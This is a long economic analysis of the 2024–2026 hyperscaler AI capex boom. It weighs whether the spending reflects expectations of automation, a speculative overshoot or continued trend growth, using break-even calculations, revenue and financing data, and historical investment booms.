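A company can build to fill signed contracts without having a view about automation, but some of the largest customers are AI laboratories whose leaders do have one. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described millions of AI systems "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", possibly as early as 2026. He later moved the date to about 2028. He has also written that the industry's infrastructure spending could reach several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Expectations of automation may therefore have influenced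 the hyperscalers' budgets through their customers' orders. Amazon needs only to expect that Anthropic will pay, though Anthropic's investors have to believe something closer to Amodei's forecast.

By 2026, companies were making claims of this size to their investors. In its May filing to list its shares, SpaceX set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit every year, with the first deployments as early as 2028. The same month, Elon Musk forecast that the economy would probably double in five or six years.

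Researchers' expectations had shifted by about the time spending took off. Wachter and Wachter cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the combined forecast was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. Researchers don't set capital budgets, and the hyperscalers may have reacted to cloud sales rather than forecasts like these. Still, the timing fits the claim that expectations changed first.

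### What the planned spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer what executives believe from what they spend rather than what they say, an approach economists call revealed preference. They assume that companies expect to break even on the last dollar they invest, so a smaller gain in productivity than they expect would leave them with a loss.

The paper divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each, output depends on productivity and capital, with diminishing returns to capital. A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the return investors require, which the paper sets at 15% a year for AI, and the wear on the equipment, which it sets at 25%. If productivity rises by some multiple, the amount of capital worth owning rises by the same multiple. The required return affects the level of capital but not this multiple.

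Before the boom, the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor *m*. The companies replace the old equipment that has worn out, expand their capital to *m* times its former size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

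total investment over four years = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*)

Actual and planned capital spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. Based on that total, the spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its old level.

Much of that total had not yet been spent. It includes an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which none of the five companies had given formal guidance. The table shows the same formula applied to shorter periods. It also shows each result converted into yearly output, starting from the paper's pre-boom figure of $870 billion for the AI sector, and then into Davidson's terms, at $500 billion for each 1% of tasks.

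| Capex counted | Productivity multiple | Added output per year | Equivalent share of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 1.4 | $0.3 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.0 | $0.8 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2024–2027 | 2.7 | $1.5 trillion | 2.9% |

The capital that companies installed in 2024 and 2025 could therefore pay for itself if AI automated less than 1% of cognitive tasks. This conversion assumes that AI companies collect all the value of the work. If customers kept half of it, the shares in the last column would double, and the spending planned through 2027 would almost exactly match Davidson's 6%. On that assumption, the companies were behaving as if AI would meet the condition by about 2027. They probably would not need to expect that much automation to justify what they had spent by the end of 2025.

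Wachter and Wachter assume that the jump in productivity had already happened before 2024. The boom is an early wake-up only if companies invested in anticipation of a jump, and another part of the model shows how that could work. In both 2028 and 2029, the model assumes a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump the following year. That possibility alone raises the amount of capital worth owning by 78%, before anyone knows whether the jump will come.

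The same formula also applies to the start of the boom. The spending in 2024 and 2025 implies that companies wanted about 38% more capital. A roughly one-in-four chance that productivity would jump 2.7-fold the next year would justify that increase, even before any gain arrived. The chance would have to be temporary, because a permanent chance that high would make the AI sector infinitely valuable in this model. Investors who thought large-scale automation was possible but unlikely could therefore have produced the boom.

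The hyperscalers spent less than they would have if they had fully believed the laboratories. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's description as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the output the model projects for the AI sector after 2027, and reaching it would take roughly three more 2.7-fold jumps. In GATE, a planner who expects full automation would have spent about 60 times as much in 2025 as the hyperscalers did.

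### Rivalry and error

The calculation shows what companies believe only if they invest for the reason it assumes. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may have been collectively overoptimistic, as they were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. In that case the spending would still reflect their beliefs, but the productivity gain would never appear. That is a serious objection to the stricter version of the wake-up, which requires AI to have the abilities investors saw in it, but not to the version defined by expectations, which can be met even if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

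Rivalry is more damaging to the claim about motive. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company invests as if it might win, and together they build more than the market can use. A company may also invest to avoid losing existing customers to rivals, so it could spend heavily even if it expects only modest total benefits from AI.

Wachter and Wachter try to allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only one left in 2027. The implied multiples are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Every company seems to expect its own AI business to become far more productive. But the calculation doesn't distinguish growth in the whole market from customers won from a rival. Oracle could justify its spending by taking business from Amazon, even if AI automated very little work.

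Other biases would make the estimate too low. Cautious managers may invest less than would be profitable, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices up. In either case, managers would expect a larger gain than their spending suggests. The $155 billion starting point also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If the companies had less AI capital than that figure implies, the jump they are preparing for is larger than estimated.

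The expectation of automation was probably one cause of the boom, since the laboratories' commitments are hard to explain without it. It's much less certain how much of the hyperscalers' spending it explains. The growth in that spending in 2024 and 2025 was small enough that ordinary expectations of cloud demand and fear of losing to a rival could have produced most of it. The plans for 2026 and 2027 are harder to explain that way.

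### Proposed dates for the wake-up

When Scott Alexander reviewed Davidson's model in 2023, he gave its wake-up date as about 2034 and thought this already felt far too conservative. He wasn't sure whether the world was past wake-up, because investors were not yet as obsessed with AI as a wartime country is with munitions, one of Davidson's comparisons. He thought the model used a single date for convenience, and that the real wake-up was a gradual process that had started and would intensify.

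He was judging the mood more than the spending, since hyperscaler capex fell slightly that year. If he was right, excitement about AI came about a year before the spending. The wartime comparison still fails for 2025, when the five companies' capex was 1.2% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter note that this was just below the telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

Crox expected most of society to wake up in 2026 in his central scenario, and between 2025 and 2028 across his assumptions. He tied this wake-up to AI that can automate 20% of AI research and development, while Davidson uses 6% of all cognitive tasks. At the two-to-one ratio in Davidson's example, 20% of AI research and development corresponds to about 10% of all cognitive tasks, so AI would reach Crox's threshold somewhat later than Davidson's.

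Crox predicted that the 2026 wake-up would bring a surge of investment in semiconductors, energy and AI companies, along with mass layoffs in some industries that employers would attribute to AI. The surge in capital spending began two years earlier, in 2024, and was much larger by 2026. The employment data that Stanford HAI reported in 2026 did not show layoffs on that scale. If AI did meet Davidson's condition in the second half of 2026, investors moved about two years before it did, and AI met the condition about ten years earlier than in his median simulation.

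## The case that the boom is a speculative overshoot

Investors who start building two years before AI can do the work may never get their money back. An overshoot is spending on assets that will not earn enough over their working lives to repay their cost plus the return that investors required:

cost of the assets > present value of (revenue they earn − cost of running them)

Present value discounts later income by the required return, so a dollar due in 2030 counts for less than a dollar due in 2026.

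This definition can apply whether or not AI works. A company can lose money on a data centre because AI disappoints its customers, or because good AI is so widely available that competition pushes the price of computing down to little more than the cost of electricity. The definition doesn't depend on share prices either, since a company's stock can halve while its data centres still earn back their cost.

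Some spending is merely ahead of demand. If a data centre stands half empty for a year and then fills up, its owner may still recover the money. How long an owner can wait depends mostly on how long the chips last.

### What the 2025 spending has to earn

The hyperscalers probably spent about $230 billion on AI in 2025, of which roughly $150 billion went on equipment and $80 billion on buildings and power. Suppose investors require 10% a year and the buildings last 20 years, which Goldman Sachs gives as the usual accounting life. The yearly income needed to repay a cost over *n* years at a return *r* is:

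yearly income = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

The buildings need to bring in about $9 billion a year. The equipment needs to bring in $34 billion a year if it lasts six years and $60 billion if it lasts three. If half of revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, revenue has to be twice the combined amount, or $88 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years and $139 billion if it lasts three.

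The table repeats the calculation with a 15% return, the rate Wachter and Wachter assume for AI, and for all $413 billion of the five companies' capex in calendar 2025. It shows the yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars.

| Life of the chips | AI capex, 10% return | AI capex, 15% return | All capex, 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 139 | 157 | 254 |
| 4 years | 113 | 131 | 206 |
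| 6 years | 88 | 105 | 159 |

The 50% margin is a guess, and at 60% every figure would fall by a sixth. Wachter and Wachter's model can't detect an overshoot because it assumes that companies break even.

How long the chips last makes the largest difference, and it's disputed. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, according to Fitzgerald. But Nvidia releases a new chip design every year, and an old chip becomes worthless once a new one can do the same work for less than the old one's running costs. Goldman Sachs found that rents for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips were still high enough to suggest lives of five or six years or more, though the current shortage could explain those rents. In Goldman's baseline, the industry spends $5.1 trillion on computing equipment between 2026 and 2031. Depreciation over those years comes to $2.6 trillion if chips last six years and $4.0 trillion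 if they last three.

Short chip lives also make it expensive to build too early. If no customers came for the first two years, owners of six-year chips would then need $138 billion a year instead of $88 billion. Owners of three-year chips would need $423 billion in the one year they had left. If automation arrived two years later than expected, owners of six-year chips could survive the mistake, but the spending on three-year chips would almost certainly be an overshoot.

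### The gap between revenue and capex

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI's sales had reached an annual rate of roughly $20 billion by December, but its revenue for the full year was lower. Together the two companies took in less than $25 billion, while the hyperscalers' AI capex was at least nine times as much. The gap was wider in 2024, when Anthropic's revenue was $386 million.

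A ratio like this, which sceptics often cite, overstates the problem because it compares one year of sales with spending on equipment that lasts several years. Much of the equipment bought in 2025 also did not start running until 2026. A fairer test is whether revenue in 2026 reached the $88 billion to $139 billion that the 2025 spending requires.

Anthropic's figures come from its share-listing documents, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) includes those for the third quarter. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Its quarterly revenue figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and OpenAI declined to comment. However, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. That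 interview and the later estimate for November appear in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Revenue | Amount | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | the company, in its filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | the company, in its filing |
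| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | one unnamed person |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of September | close to $50 billion | its finance chief |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November | $50 billion | unnamed people |

A higher figure of $70 billion for OpenAI circulated in the autumn, but it appears to be the company's target for the end of the year (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The two laboratories calculate revenue differently, so their sum is approximate.

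Anthropic and OpenAI together sold about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. That is within the break-even range for the 2025 spending, but the data centre owners receive only what the laboratories pay for computing. Anthropic's computing bill was about $9.9 billion for the quarter, or $39 billion a year, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. The total of $89 billion is almost exactly the revenue required to break even on the 2025 spending if chips last six years. Some of that money goes to suppliers other than the five hyperscalers, but the hyperscalers also have many other customers.

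Cloud sales lead to a similar conclusion. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*, and Google's more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow*. Together, their quarterly revenue was at least $28 billion higher than a year earlier, an annual rate of about $113 billion. The increase can't simply be added to the $89 billion, because part of it came from ordinary cloud services and part from the laboratories' payments.

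The spending of 2025 therefore looks likely to pay for itself if the chips last six years. The sceptics have a better case once 2026 is included. AI capex from 2024 to 2026 adds up to at least $940 billion. By the same calculation, paying for it would take about $360 billion of revenue a year if the chips last six years, or $570 billion if they last three, so AI revenue would have to grow several-fold again, and quickly.

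Revenue growth has become less certain. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between September and the end of November and was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed people cited by Hindustan Times. They blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months are not much evidence, but OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments to meet by 2030.

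### Who pays the laboratories' bills

A data centre's owner can break even while its tenant loses money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. It spent about two dollars for every dollar customers paid it, and investors covered the difference. If customers never pay enough to cover its costs, the boom is an overshoot even if Microsoft receives all its rent, because OpenAI's shareholders will have taken the loss.

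Anthropic depends much less on investors. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million on $16.3 billion of revenue, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash. Its net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

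Some investors in AI laboratories also supply them. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, six companies that sell AI chips or computing (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale. If a chip company pays $1 billion for shares in a laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on that company's chips, the chip company reports $1 billion of sales that it funded itself. It has sold real chips and owns real shares, but if the laboratory fails, it loses a customer and an investment at the same time. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price.

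Circular funding can't explain most of Anthropic's orders. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, and its suppliers invested $26 billion in its listing, about 3% of that amount. Other investors put in $81 billion. OpenAI is more of a concern, because it needs outside money to pay for its current computing, and Oracle and Nvidia both rely on it as a major customer.

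### From profits to borrowed money

In 2025 the usual reply to talk of a bubble was that rich companies were spending their own profits. Hoffman (2025), in *The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies*, argued that railway and telecoms companies had borrowed to build, and their lenders failed with them, whereas Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could pay from their existing businesses. She also reported a reply from Morgan Stanley's analysts that at companies such as Google and Oracle, capex as a share of sales was already close to the telecoms boom's peak. Counting leases, which capex leaves out, made the comparison worse.

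A year later the argument was only partly true. In the third quarter of 2026, the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capex, and their $199 billion in operating cash flow covered 87% of it, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A $61 billion surplus a year earlier had become a shortfall of about $32 billion, and only Microsoft could still cover its spending from its own cash flow. The source is not strong, but Fitzgerald also found that Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow that quarter.

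The companies have filled the gap by selling shares and borrowing. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale in June (Veiga, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). By October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from shareholders (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). By the middle of that month, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds, 90% more than in all of 2025.

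Selling shares is safer than borrowing, because a shareholder can't force a company into default. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, noted that Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But he concluded that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

The neoclouds are in a weaker position. By late November, investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. If the 2025 spending had to earn 18% instead of 10%, it would need $116 billion a year in revenue instead of $88 billion, even if the chips lasted six years. Expensive credit can therefore turn a sound project into an overshoot even if what AI can do stays the same. The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX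 also reached record highs.

Share prices fell sharply that month, and the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record. Channel NewsAsia's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* lists AI debt, the American midterm elections, proposed tariffs and rising inflation among the causes. The fall doesn't settle whether the data centres will be profitable. By then Nvidia's share price was only 9.8 times its expected yearly earnings, down from 25 at the start of the year, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage*. In most bubbles investors pay too much for each dollar of forecast profit, but here they seem to have doubted the forecasts while the companies kept planning to spend more in 2027.

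### A shortage now and a surplus later

Companies building data centres say they can't keep up with demand. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, said in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) that AI differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the new capacity. Empty data centres would be the clearest sign of an overshoot, and so far there are few.

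Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights thinks the shortage will lead to a surplus, because high prices persuade many companies to build at once and the new capacity arrives together a few years later. He estimates from electricity companies' announcements that data-centre operators have committed to 171 gigawatts of new capacity. The forecasts he has collected predict, on average, that AI will need only 83 gigawatts more by 2030.

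The supply estimate is probably too high, or at least assumes the capacity will arrive too soon. The 171 gigawatts have no common completion date, and a developer can reserve power for a site and never fill it. Chips, the largest part of the cost, go in last, so a company that sees demand weakening can still avoid most of the expense.

Full data centres are also weaker evidence of customer demand than they seem. Jonathan Cofsky, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, told Mint that the leading laboratories account for a significant share of long-term commitments. These laboratories use much of their computing for research and training, which no customer has yet paid for, so a data centre can be full because a laboratory expects its next model to sell.

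### Acemoglu's estimate

Some economists expect AI to add too little to output to repay such sums. The best-known estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by how much it saves:

gain in productivity = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating within ten years × saving in total cost

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that about 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 27%, which is about 14% of their total costs. Multiplying the share of tasks by the total cost saving gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, usually rounded to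 0.7%.

Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% is close to the 6% of cognitive tasks in Davidson's wake-up condition, but in Davidson's model AI replaces the worker, while in Acemoglu's it saves about a quarter of the worker's time.

If Acemoglu is right, the boom is an overshoot. His 0.66% gain, applied generously to a world economy of $100 trillion, comes to $660 billion a year by around 2034. If AI suppliers collected half of that, they would earn $330 billion, slightly less than the $360 billion needed to justify the spending of 2024 to 2026, and they would earn it long after the chips from those years had gone out of use.

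However, his estimate relies on experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which could help with a task but seldom finish a long project. His main estimate also leaves out new products and faster science. Revenue is still consistent with his forecast. In late 2026, customers were paying the two laboratories $108 billion a year, about a sixth of his ten-year gain. But if that figure only doubled every year, it would pass his total in 2029.

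### Railways and telecoms

Past investment booms offer a rough guide to scale. Vanguard measures how far investment rose as a share of GDP after each boom began.

| Boom | Rise in share of GDP | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | about 1.3 percentage points at the peak | about 5 years |
| Telecoms | about 1.2 points at the peak | 5 to 6 years |
| AI | about 1.1 points so far | 3 to 4 years |

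By this measure, AI has almost reached the size of the earlier booms in less time. Each boom's total share of the economy depends heavily on what one counts. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, while the five hyperscalers' worldwide capex was forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. The British railway boom of the 1840s was much bigger, at around 7% of national income by common estimates.

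The AI boom looks large or small depending on which measure of business investment it is compared with. Hoffman put AI at 2% to 3% of American capital spending in 2025, compared with 6% to 20% for railways in the 1840s. Richard de Chazal, an economist at the investment bank William Blair, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 28% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2025.

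Both earlier booms ruined investors but left useful infrastructure behind. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, but many of the lines are still in use. After the telecoms crash, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and much of their fibre lay unused for years. Later owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry broadband traffic. Fibre lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end can make an old cable carry far more data.

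An AI bust would leave less of lasting use than a railway bust, in which a company that built ten years too early could still leave its creditors a working line. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of the cost of the AI build-out, would last. The equipment that makes up the rest would be cheap to rent for a few years and then obsolete, so a neocloud that built ten years too early would leave mostly scrap. Even the buildings and power connections may age badly. Goldman Sachs warns that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

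### How investors could be right about AI and still lose money

The boom could be both an overshoot and a wake-up. If AI met Davidson's condition and firms deployed it fully, it would create about $3 trillion of value a year. But if competition among AI companies let customers keep 90% of that value, the suppliers would earn $300 billion a year. That is less than the $360 billion needed to repay the spending of 2024 to 2026, so investors would lose money even if they were right about automation.

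AI companies have begun to compete on price. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and investors worry that customers will move to cheaper models. The companies' ambitions could intensify this competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Even if several companies are right that someone will succeed, most of their shareholders could still lose money.

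Investors could also correctly predict which companies will profit but expect the profits too early. If chips last three years and revenue arrives two years late, investors have one year instead of three to recover their cost, so they need triple the annual revenue.

A fall in capital spending would not by itself show that AI had failed. The amount of work customers give to AI is better evidence. If rental prices for old chips collapsed while AI use kept rising, the likely cause would be competition or better hardware, and the wake-up could still be real. If rental prices and use fell together, investors would probably have misjudged what AI could do. If six-year-old chips still rented at steady prices and customers rather than investors covered the laboratories' costs, that would be evidence against either kind of overshoot.

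An early test will come in the year to September 2027, when about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. It has enough cash to pay even if sales stall, but the money would then come mostly from its investors.

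## The case that the boom is growth expected before automation

Companies were raising their spending on AI long before 2024, and they may have carried on because their products were useful and their cloud customers wanted more computing. If so, the boom could have been sensible without being a wake-up, since nobody had to change their mind about whether AI will automate most work.

This explanation includes a claim about motives and a claim that spending stayed close to trends already visible. The claim about spending is easier to check, although the result depends heavily on which trend is used.

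### Trends from before the boom

Training costs were rising steeply well before hyperscaler capex took off. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. The cost of each training run was the value its hardware lost during the run, at about 32% a year, plus electricity. These costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. The newest models in the data came out in 2023, so the boom can't have produced the trend.

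Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run, which used it for only a few months. They found that such purchase prices grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware for one frontier model would have cost about $5 billion by early 2025. Five companies each buying that much would have spent about $25 billion, a sixth of the hyperscalers' estimated spending on AI equipment that year. Anyone who knew this trend in 2023 had reason to expect capex to rise, but by much less than it did.

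Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. That exceeds both the 2.6-fold growth Davidson expected after wake-up and the top of Cottier and colleagues' 90% confidence interval (2.9-fold). But cost growth hasn't necessarily sped up. Epoch doesn't say when the 3.5-fold growth began, and its figure for training computation, fivefold a year, covers only language models and starts in 2020. If the cost figure covers the same models and years, it averages growth from before and after the boom began.

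*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) derives a similar rate from the growth in computation. The computation used for the largest models had doubled every six months for 15 years, which is a 16-fold rise every two years. Chips became twice as efficient every two years, so spending must have risen eightfold over each two-year period, or about 2.8-fold a year. If this continues, the paper says, training runs could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

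A company can pay for a $40 million training run out of an ordinary research budget, but nobody would spend a trillion dollars on one without expecting AI to do a large share of the world's work. Spending on training runs can therefore keep growing without a change in beliefs about AI, but only while the sums remain fairly small.

Hyperscaler capex was growing too, though more slowly. According to Voronoi, a chart-sharing site and not a strong source, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, an increase of 32% a year. Vanguard's series rises from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or 28% a year. The companies were mostly building cloud data centres, and Amazon was also expanding its warehouses to handle online shopping during the pandemic.

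The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown much faster than capex. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

### How the base year changes the verdict

Capex was flat in 2023, so growth measured from that year looks much faster than growth measured from 2022. In Wachter and Wachter's totals, the five hyperscalers' spending rose 59% a year from 2023 to 2025 but 35% a year from 2022 to 2025. Vanguard's totals are slightly higher and go back further.

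| Base year | Yearly growth to 2025 | Yearly growth to 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34% | 41% |
| 2021 | 33% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 49% |
| 2023 | 64% | 72% |

Growth from 2022 to 2025 was modestly faster than the 28% growth of 2020 to 2022. If the comparison starts in 2023, the growth rate appears to have doubled.

If capex had kept to its old trend of 28% growth a year after 2022, the companies would have spent $204 billion in 2023, $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025, a total of $798 billion. They actually spent $811 billion, within 2% of that total. Spending was below the trend in 2023 and 2024 and above it in 2025. The trend no longer fits in 2026, when it gives $427 billion and Vanguard's figure is $777 billion.

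The match up to 2025 is partly a coincidence, because what the companies were buying had changed. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* put the five companies' 2026 spending at about $602 billion, with roughly 75% going to AI. That leaves about $150 billion for everything else, close to what they spent in total in 2022 or 2023. AI apparently accounted for all the growth since then, while spending on ordinary cloud computing and warehouses stayed flat. The extended line therefore fits the companies' total capex fairly well, but it doesn't show that AI spending stayed on an earlier path.

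### Whether the trend broke

Nobody seems to have published a formal test for a break in the growth rate of hyperscaler capex. Such a test would fit one growth rate to the whole period, then separate rates before and after a possible break, and check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. Epoch AI instead fits a single exponential to the data after the second quarter of 2023. This gives growth of about 70% a year, but it assumes the starting point without testing it.

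Chip sales provide the nearest thing to a test. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It saw signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Not all suppliers shared that lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

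Chip sales jumped a year before capex did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 a year later. At the prices Epoch lists, Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI chips rose from $2.5 billion to $11.4 billion. Hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023, so either the hyperscalers cut other spending to pay for chips or much of the increase went to other buyers.

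John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth in hyperscale data centres had been particularly strong since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If AI spending did break from its trend, it probably did so in the year after that release. Davidson's idea of wake-up would suggest a sudden rise after a striking demonstration. But ChatGPT was also a popular new product, and a company could buy chips to run it without having a view about full automation.

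### Christiano's argument for heavy early investment

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a theoretical reason to expect large investments without a distinct wake-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff, replied to passages from the essay and debated Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Christiano reasons backwards from the most powerful system. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. The same logic applies to the AI before that one, and so on back to products that are only somewhat useful. Competitors take each of these steps as soon as it is profitable, so AI is already a huge business by the time anyone can build the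 most powerful system.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated annual research and development spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for hardware. He expected investment to reach trillions, with soaring valuations for AI companies, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing and fierce competition for inputs. He thought investors would pay mostly in the hope of future profit, although he also expected AI revenue to be in the trillions by then.

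He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Nothing that abrupt has happened. The hyperscalers' AI capex, which covers much more than research, grew two- to threefold in 2025 and will probably grow about 2.5-fold in 2026.

Yudkowsky replied that an early version of a technology can have almost none of the final version's effect even if it contains nearly all of its ideas. He pointed out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have nowhere near a tenth of humanity's impact. He also argued that a board may hold back when an AI is slightly worse, then invest heavily all at once after an exciting result. This sudden investment is close to Davidson's wake-up, and the jump in chip sales in 2023 looks somewhat like it.

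Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars, because he expected regulation to keep it from earning much in most industries. With AI investment at about $1 trillion in 2026, that doubt looks mistaken. The boom is weaker evidence about his central claim, that the last step to transformative AI will be abrupt. Christiano himself suggested that Yudkowsky's view might allow for years of rising investment before AI suddenly took off.

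Christiano's argument supports only part of the case for ordinary growth. It explains why investment could rise without a single wake-up moment. But the investors he describes are paying for AI that they expect to be extraordinarily valuable, so their beliefs still change, though gradually.

His argument also doesn't determine how fast spending should grow. Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have kept it under $200 million in 2025. Anthropic, which sells much of its AI to programmers, had $4.6 billion in revenue that year.

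### Who expected the growth

Analysts underestimated the growth in capital spending in both 2024 and 2025, which suggests that spending was not simply following a visible trend. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts' estimates at the start of each year implied capex growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. In December 2025, the analysts' estimate for 2026 was $527 billion.

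The table compares these forecasts, in billions of dollars, with two simple rules. The analysts' figures for 2024 and 2025 come from applying 20% growth to Vanguard's totals, and Goldman may count a slightly different group of companies.

| Year | Analysts, around the start of the year | 2020–2022 growth, extended from 2022 | Same growth as the year before | Vanguard's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
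| 2024 | 185 | 261 | 149 | 241 |
| 2025 | 289 | 334 | 377 | 416 |
| 2026 | 527 | 427 | 718 | 777 (forecast) |

Capital spending beat the analysts' forecasts by 30% in 2024, 44% in 2025 and about 47% in 2026. These errors don't prove that spending left its old trend, because the analysts forecast less spending than the trend implied. Extending the growth of 2020 to 2022 would have given a closer forecast in both 2024 and 2025.

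Analysts also rely on what companies tell them. FactSet (2026) noted in July that their estimates were close to the companies' guidance, and that upward revisions kept delaying the year in which growth was expected to peak. The four largest companies' guidance for 2026 rose by roughly $100 billion between January and July, according to Fitzgerald. Unless managers deliberately guided low, the growth surprised them as well.

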